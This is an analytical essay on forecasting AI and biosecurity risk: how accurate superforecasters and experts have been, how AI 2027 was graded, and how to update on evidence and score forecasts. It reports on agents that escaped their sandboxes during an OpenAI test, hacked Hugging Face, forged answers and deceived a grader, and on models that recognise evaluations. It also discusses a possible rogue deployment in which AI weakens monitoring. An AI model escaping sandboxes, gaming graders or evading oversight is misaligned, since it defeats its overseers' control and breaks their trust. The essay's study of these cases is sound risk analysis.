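The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of several risks by 2100. The most accurate group did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and that none was statistically significant.

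The study could easily have missed a real relationship between forecasting skill and concern about AI, because a score on only 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, and that its true correlation with concern is 0.3. Luck would then halve the observed correlation to 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that counts as significant with 169 participants, so the study would miss the relationship about half the time. It would do so more often if some participants didn't answer every question, or if several questions depended on the same trend, as the four on AI did.

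A very strong relationship would probably have shown up. On the same assumptions, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, well above the threshold. The result therefore counts equally against the claims that good forecasters overwhelmingly dismiss the danger and that they overwhelmingly accept it. They could still lean modestly either way.

The other difficulty is that skill at forecasting short-run questions may not carry over to extinction at all. Karger and colleagues describe existential risk as a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes, and the price of hydrogen is a very distant proxy for human extinction. The next large group of XPT questions, which resolves in 2030, includes slightly closer proxies, such as labour-force participation in rich countries and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths (both groups expected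 about two). Those results will also show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from people who forecast well over two or three.

### Later forecasts of AI capabilities

Experts on the LEAP panel have since underestimated AI on another benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

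A reader's comment below the article points out that the section behind this jump had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, covering three different problems in all. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

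The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours, on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That result was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts'.

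Extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate here too. METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every four months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes more than six hours by the end of December. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, so they expected progress to slow down.

The forecast may be hard to grade because METR's measurements changed during the year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of evaluations, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A time horizon measured on these tasks may not be comparable with the one the panel was asked to forecast.

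The new tasks also show how narrow the earlier successes were. Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research staff. On real tasks inside the companies, AI was 80% reliable only for tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. An extrapolation from a general index of AI capability gives a limit of nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. LEAP's medians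 for METR's measure were far too low if that estimate is right, but they would have been far too high as predictions of how much real research AI could do.

### A scenario that its authors grade

*AI 2027* is a much more detailed forecast than any survey answer. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a narrative in which companies fully automate coding at the start of 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone. Its authors include Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

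Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander says in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who didn't check the date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. This is impressive if true, but Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. For each measurable prediction, it estimates the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means half as fast.

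| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion for a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | A curve from the authors' forecasting model | 104% of the pace of the curve they intended, 66% of the one they published |
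| Acceleration of AI research by AI | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Behind schedule |

Their overall figure in February 2026 was about 65%. In July they added that it was more like 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

At 65% of the predicted pace, full coding automation would come about 32 months after publication instead of 21, in late 2027, and superintelligence would come in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. But *AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts at the time, so a pace below 100% doesn't by itself show that they were overconfident.

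The overall figure depends on several judgement calls. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so they at least didn't choose the most flattering result.

The time horizon forecast is harder to grade fairly because the published graph contained an error. Progress kept up with the intended curve (104%) but fell well short of the published one (66%). Forecasters should normally be graded on what they publish, so 66% seems the better grade, even if 104% is more informative about the underlying model.

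Grading the forecast of research acceleration raises a similar problem. The AI Futures Project explains that it wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group now thinks AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as they had originally believed it was in early 2025, and suggests that the grade is therefore arguably too harsh. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the rate of progress, but misjudging the starting point is also a forecasting error.

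The scenario's verbal predictions depend even more on the grader's judgment. Its authors predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 but that few people would use them. They graded this as seemingly correct, citing a ChatGPT agent that booked a trip in its launch video. They also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. They conceded that they hadn't seen much of this but gave themselves credit for the spirit of the prediction, which another grader could have marked wrong.

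The authors published a spreadsheet of their measurable predictions and outcomes, so anyone can redo the calculations. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which it called one month behind. The scenario was only five months old in August, so progress predicted to take five months took six, a pace of about 83%. That is closer to 65% than "one month behind" suggests. The review also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

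Influential forecasts of this kind need more outside checks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, finds that the field lacks resolved forecasts for measuring calibration and independent validation of its main models. It recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. The AI Futures Project meets that condition because it isn't an AI company, but it still evaluates its own forecasts.

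### Revisions in both directions

The authors have changed their minds several times since publishing the scenario.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates all coding | Start of 2027 in the scenario |
| Early 2026 | Same | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Same | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028; Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
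| August 2026 | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo's median about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Same | All six authors of the update expect it in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) presented the April change as proof that its authors revise in both directions. Good forecasters should do this, because anyone who can foresee that their next revision will bring the date forward should bring it forward now. A consistent forecaster's revisions therefore look unpredictable in advance.

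By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also doubted their method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other indicators, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns, and their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

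The November revision was much larger, moving Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later.

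Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and his colleagues' model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at less than 4%. Other specialists were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lifland and his colleagues then looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

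They may also have reacted too strongly to one report. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. At 1.3 times, AI itself would have contributed a speedup of only about 1.2 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%.

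*AI 2027* can therefore look slightly ahead of its time or far too fast, depending on the comparison. The five-month lead measures only AI's contribution to progress at one company, while the 75% figure is an average of many measures across the industry. Naam compares the scenario's task lengths with real work at OpenAI and finds them more than 100 times too long, though the scenario used METR's kind of task and its authors had expected a gap between such tasks and real work. A reader who sees only one of these comparisons will misjudge how the forecast is doing.

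The new forecast also applies only if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Anthropic announced its pause and six-week delay less than three weeks after the update. If no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters and their critics will have to argue about whether the slowdown was substantial.

### Sixty years of predictions

AI researchers have a long record of predicting human-level machines too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985, no machine came close to that.

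Simon was not typical, though. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 1% expected a computer to have adult human intelligence within about ten years, and another 17% within about twenty. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces both sets of results. The record looks more uniformly optimistic than it was because people remember the bold predictions that failed.

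*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collects 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, among experts and non-experts alike. A predicted date that stays 20 years away no matter when the prediction is made is suspicious, because it is soon enough to make the subject seem important, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it.

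Recent surveys no longer fit the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found, in which forecasters keep placing AI about the same number of years away. Between the 2016 and 2024 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier. If researchers had kept predicting the same number of years, the date would have moved eight years further into the future. They may now be overreacting to the success of chatbots, but that would be a different error.

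Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, is old enough to check in part. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2022, and a 50% chance that they would exist by 2040. No such machine existed in 2022, an outcome the median respondent had considered 90% likely.

Long-range political forecasts are a closer parallel to questions about catastrophe, because the events are rare and the forecasters had to wait decades for the answers. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on about twenty years of forecasts by 284 experts. Crude statistical rules outperformed the experts, much as they did in the XPT. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that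 looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

So people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead, and expertise sometimes helps. But nobody could have predicted from the specialists' credentials which of the two subjects they would forecast well. There are no resolved cases to show whether experts can forecast extinction by AI.

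### From capabilities to harm

Superforecasters in the XPT underestimated how fast AI would progress, which justifies raising their estimate of the danger. But that would close only part of the gap between them and the experts, because even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was a sixth of the experts'.

The remaining difference is about what powerful AI would do, which the resolved questions barely address. Neither the XPT's questions about biological and nuclear weapons nor the benchmark questions cover harm caused by AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* on events in 2025, but the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone is set years after anything they could check. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether the systems will pursue aims of their own.

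The 1972 poll also included a question about the danger that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the danger negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Nobody can yet say which of them were right.

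## Which early evidence could move both sides

People who disagree about the danger of AI can learn from events long before anyone knows how the century turns out. An incident, a test result or a laboratory trial counts as evidence if it is more likely under one view than under the other.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI system will break out of a test within some period if AI is on a path to catastrophe, and a 50% chance if it is not, since companies also make ordinary mistakes. If one does, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. She converts her probability of catastrophe into odds, multiplies them by 1.6 and converts the result back into a probability. If the period passes without a breakout, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

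| Starting probability | Starting odds | After an incident | After no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 28.6% | 9.1% |

Two people who start at 1% and 20% and accept the same likelihood ratio of 1.6 both update correctly, yet the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 27. The second person's odds remain about 25 times the first's, because both people multiplied their odds by the same number. Much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1,000, would bring them to practical agreement, at 91% and 99.6%. Ten independent incidents with a ratio of 1.6 each would take them to 53% and 96%, but incidents that involve related models and the same company are far from independent.

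The last column matters as much as the one before it, because anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident has to lower it if no incident comes. The person who starts at 20% gives the incident a 56% chance. Her estimate would rise to 28.6% if it happened and fall to 9.1% if it didn't, and the average of those two, weighted by their chances, is 20%. If she would stay at 20% after a quiet period, she shouldn't move after an incident either.

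### What happened at Hugging Face

The most discussed incident so far began in July 2026, during a routine test of how well two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, which plan and use tools to finish long tasks, inside sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet. Some of these agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

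Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the records at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

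The test asked each of these agents to break into a program through one particular flaw, which its designers estimate is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Within hours the agents had found a way to forge the answers. They had also read the paper that describes the test and wrongly inferred that an automated grader would check how they got their answers. Most of their later work went into fooling this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined it anyway. Some ruined their own chances of passing to collect information for the others.

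About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, which seem to have been small trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the work, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

In its own technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the test. It also describes missed warnings. Agents in training had begun leaving each other messages in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

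The independent account also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on site, depended on OpenAI for their data and couldn't question the main model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

### Loss of control or a badly secured test

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives the most alarming interpretation by anyone who has seen the records, and stresses that it is her personal view. She writes that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that by about the end of February 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep running inside an AI company without permission and hide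 it. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while people handed them more and more of the work.

Others share her alarm without going as far. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the world doesn't know how to build such systems safely (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the break-in as its first indication of loss of control. Even Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype, calls the break-in a wake-up call and wants the industry to slow down or pause (*OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*).

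Khlaaf thinks this is the wrong story, and says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI escape responsibility while advertising its product. A Lawfare article likewise finds how OpenAI told the story more revealing than anything the models did. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, attributes the failure to people, who rewarded success, relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, points out that the systems hacked after OpenAI had set them a hacking test.

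Newport's point explains the hacking better than it explains the rest. According to OpenAI, one of the first agents to attack the sandbox's defences, in May, was working on a spreadsheet and tried to get onto the internet because it needed files it couldn't reach. A drive to pass the test doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing.

The evidence doesn't fully support the takeover reading either. The agents went to great lengths to deceive a grader but put very little effort into deceiving people, and Cotra grants that they weren't trying hard to be sneaky. The investigators found no sign of a plan that went beyond the test, and the attack tapered off as the agents' runs ended.

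Both readings can be partly right. Unintended access can explain how the model was able to behave this way, but not why it did. OpenAI also reports that agents had a message board and unintended internet access while it was training the research model. Training may therefore have rewarded this behaviour, in which case an engineering mistake produced a lasting tendency in the model.

Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to leave three topics out of their investigation. Evidence on those topics would help most in deciding between the interpretations.

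| Topic left out | Finding that would favour early loss of control | Finding that would favour poor test security |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the behaviour is part of a wider pattern | Agents cheat together on ordinary tasks, at several companies | They do so only in hacking tests with weak controls |
| Whether agents would do worse | Some carry on when success would seriously hurt people | They stop when the harm becomes plain |
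| How training produced the behaviour | It returns after developers repair the training environment | It disappears once the message board and internet access are gone |

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to count how often agents try to escape a sandbox, because sealing it better only changes how often they succeed.

Some evidence on the first topic already exists. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. CBS News reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller break-outs and that researchers found roughly 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki. So one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though several companies may have been careless in the same way.

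On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) asks whether the agents took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let someone run it elsewhere. In September, 14 forecasters together gave confirmation a 7% chance. A confirmed theft would be hard to explain as an attempt to pass a test. A "no" would be weaker evidence, since confirmation depends largely on what OpenAI looks for and publishes.

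### Choosing informative questions

After an incident, people argue about what it meant. They can avoid some of this by choosing questions in advance. They can rank possible questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve her forecast of the outcome she ultimately cares about.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is one way to measure how much someone can expect to learn from a question. The person who starts at 20% in the first example expects a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the question of catastrophe. Learning whether the incident happened would lower her expected score to 0.151. That is 5.8% of the improvement she would get from learning whether the catastrophe itself happens. For the person at 1%, the figure is only 0.36%. Sceptics can be fully open to evidence and still expect to learn little from most questions.

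The METR question had little value for the sceptics in the 2023 study because they thought the alarming answer was very unlikely, as Karger explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had happened. Events linked in this way form a conditional tree.

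The institute turned the answers into 75 questions with fixed resolution rules. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen. They did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table lists the top five questions from the interviews and the top two from the platforms.

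| Question | Origin | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems strip many people in a country of money, votes, movement or other basic freedoms (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% |
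| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a version of the Turing test that two technologists have bet on | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is, though the comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions that interest them for their own sake. Nearly half of the platform questions were about faster AI progress and 7% were about harm, compared with 20% of the interview questions that were about harm.

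The most informative question in the list is of limited use as an early warning, because a great many people will have died by the time it resolves. The revenue question is much safer to wait for but far less informative. Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. They recommend clusters of early indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and only weakly with one another. The four AI results in the XPT fail the second condition, because they all resulted from the same improvement in language models.

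Another approach is to track smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of a range of harms, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones, depending on whether both would come about in the same way. A run of expensive cyberattacks, for example, would be good evidence about the next cyberattack but much weaker evidence about extinction.

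The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most useful, while the experts put more weight on alignment and advanced capabilities. The 2023 adversarial collaboration showed the same split. Its sceptics rarely found theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

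The break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a demonstration, and it comes close to meeting the conditions of one of the top five questions. McCaslin and colleagues count hacking and the infiltration of key systems as power-seeking behaviours, but their question also requires that developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost more than $5 million. OpenAI's agents did hack, and the company contained them. When the investigators asked about the research model, OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. People could still dispute whether OpenAI disabled an AI because it sought power, and a resolution rule is supposed to prevent such disputes.

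The ranking is only a first attempt, because it relies on eight forecasters' quick judgements about tiny probabilities. The interviews were also laborious, but anyone can now add forecasts through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which hosts four of the most informative questions, each paired with the question about 2100.

### An indicator that came early in biology

Forecasts about engineered epidemics provide a rare case in which an indicator has already appeared but the harm has not. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, based on forecasts from 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models gained certain abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists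 on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

Most of the specialists didn't expect a model to match a team of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, then compared models with such a team and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched it.

Taken literally, the specialists' forecasts implied that the risk was already five times as high as they had thought. A specialist could accept that, or she could reply that she had imagined the ability arriving in the 2030s along with many others, and that an early pass on one written test means less. The reply is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if she had made it before seeing the result. A year without an epidemic is only weak evidence for her lower estimate, since it is just 1.01 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.3% as it is if the risk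 is 1.5%.

The indicator was still useful because the specialists also identified ways to reduce the risk. They thought mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on the models would together bring it back down to 0.4%.

A trial then tested whether good advice leads to successful laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the results. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Over the summer of 2025, the novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

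These percentages stand for four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Using the success rates that best fit the data under each hypothesis, this result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, and about 7 times as likely as if AI triples it. So the trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect on novices, but poor evidence against a moderate one. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A model fitted to all the tasks estimated the group's success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

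The two results are compatible. A model can outdo virologists at answering questions about failed experiments while a beginner who reads its answers still contaminates the samples. The trial also tested AI from mid-2025, and more capable models have come out since. It didn't include trained biologists or well-funded groups, who have more of the practical skills and might gain more from good advice. Someone who had expected AI to turn amateurs into competent virologists by 2025 should be less worried after the trial, but it provides almost no evidence about the danger from a skilled team with AI help.

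### How indicators lose their value

The virology test is now nearly useless for its original purpose. Once models score above almost all specialists, the next model will pass whether the danger is large or small, so the likelihood ratio of another pass is close to 1. Benchmarks of all kinds saturate like this, sometimes before the forecasts about them are published. Test designers respond with harder tasks, but the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

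Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that models can often recognize a test, but it does not show how often they change their behavior when they do.

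If models can recognise safety tests, the results could be much weaker evidence. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time. A pass then favours safety by about 2.5 to 1. If the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 88% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 1.1 to 1. A failure still favours danger by 12 to 1, so test recognition mostly weakens the evidence from a pass.

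In the Hugging Face case, agents attacked a real company even though they knew they were in a test that people were grading. This can count for either side. They might behave worse when no one is watching, or they may have attacked the company only to get a good grade.

The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* calls the episode a Rorschach test, and likelihood ratios show how such an event can push people's views further apart. Suppose that, after the event, a sceptic decides that a test this careless would have led to a break-in 80% of the time, whether or not AI is on a dangerous path. His likelihood ratio is 1, so his estimate that the path is dangerous stays at 1%. A worried colleague decides that agents would cooperate on this scale 80% of the time on a dangerous path and 10% of the time otherwise. Her ratio is 8, so her estimate rises from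 20% to 67%. Both updated correctly from their numbers, but they chose those numbers after seeing the result.

If the two sides had written their numbers down in June, they couldn't have changed them later to suit themselves, and they could have argued about the 10% and the 80% before either had anything to defend. A fixed rule has the same advantage when people disagree about whether an event happened. Such a rule let the Forecasting Research Institute decide quickly that the US order against Anthropic's models in June didn't count as a restricted first release.

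Commitments of this kind already exist for events much like the one at Hugging Face. In 2023, the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration recorded what they would think if AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown, or if developers had to disable a system that sought power. The institute could ask the same people what they think now and compare their answers with what they said then.

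## How to make and state a calibrated forecast

People who commit to forecasts still need a reason to think hard about them. The usual reward, a good score, comes too late for a forecast about 2100 and would never reach anyone who correctly forecast extinction. Reciprocal scoring and Bayesian truth serum avoid the wait by scoring people against other people's answers.

### Rewards without an outcome

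The XPT used a form of reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. In the version that Karger and colleagues recommend, the organiser picks forecasters with good records and randomly splits them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Both teams get the same question, for example how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Each team predicts the other team's median forecast, and within days the organiser can score each team by how far its prediction was from that median.

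A member of one team doesn't know what the other team believes, but she knows that its members are skilled, have the same evidence and are trying to predict careful people like her. Her best guess about their median is therefore the answer she thinks the evidence supports, so she has a reason to look for the right answer. Everyone doing this is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching strategy alone. But other equilibria require less work. If everyone expects everyone else to write 5% because a well-known survey found 5%, writing 5% scores well and takes no effort. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical.

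The main support for the method is a 2021 experiment on questions whose answers soon became known. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as forecasters scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. Karger and colleagues expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, because forecasters who get quick feedback take more care. The experiment was too short to test this hypothesis.

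The method can also reward a shared error. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 2%, but both teams have read the same persuasive essays and settle on 10%. One forecaster, Ines, finds the flaw in the essays and is sure that nobody on the other team has noticed it. If the score is the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's, she gets (0.02 − 0.10)² = 0.0064 for reporting 2% and a perfect 0 for reporting 10%, so she scores better by keeping her discovery to herself.

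Karger and colleagues would partly correct this by also paying for explanations that make other people's forecasts more accurate. If Ines's explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50% on some event and the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and Ines earns the difference of 0.24. But her reward can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so this method can reward her for explaining events in 2027 but not for explaining the risk in 2100.

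Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. Answers that are more common than predicted earn a bonus, because an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

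Say the question is whether the risk of extinction by AI exceeds 5%. If 60% answer yes when the average prediction was that 45% would, each yes answer scores ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29 and each no answer scores ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32.

This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried respondent therefore expects worry to be more common than calm respondents do. She thinks the group will underestimate how common it is, so she expects to earn a bonus by giving her true opinion rather than a false one. The argument requires many respondents who start from similar background assumptions.

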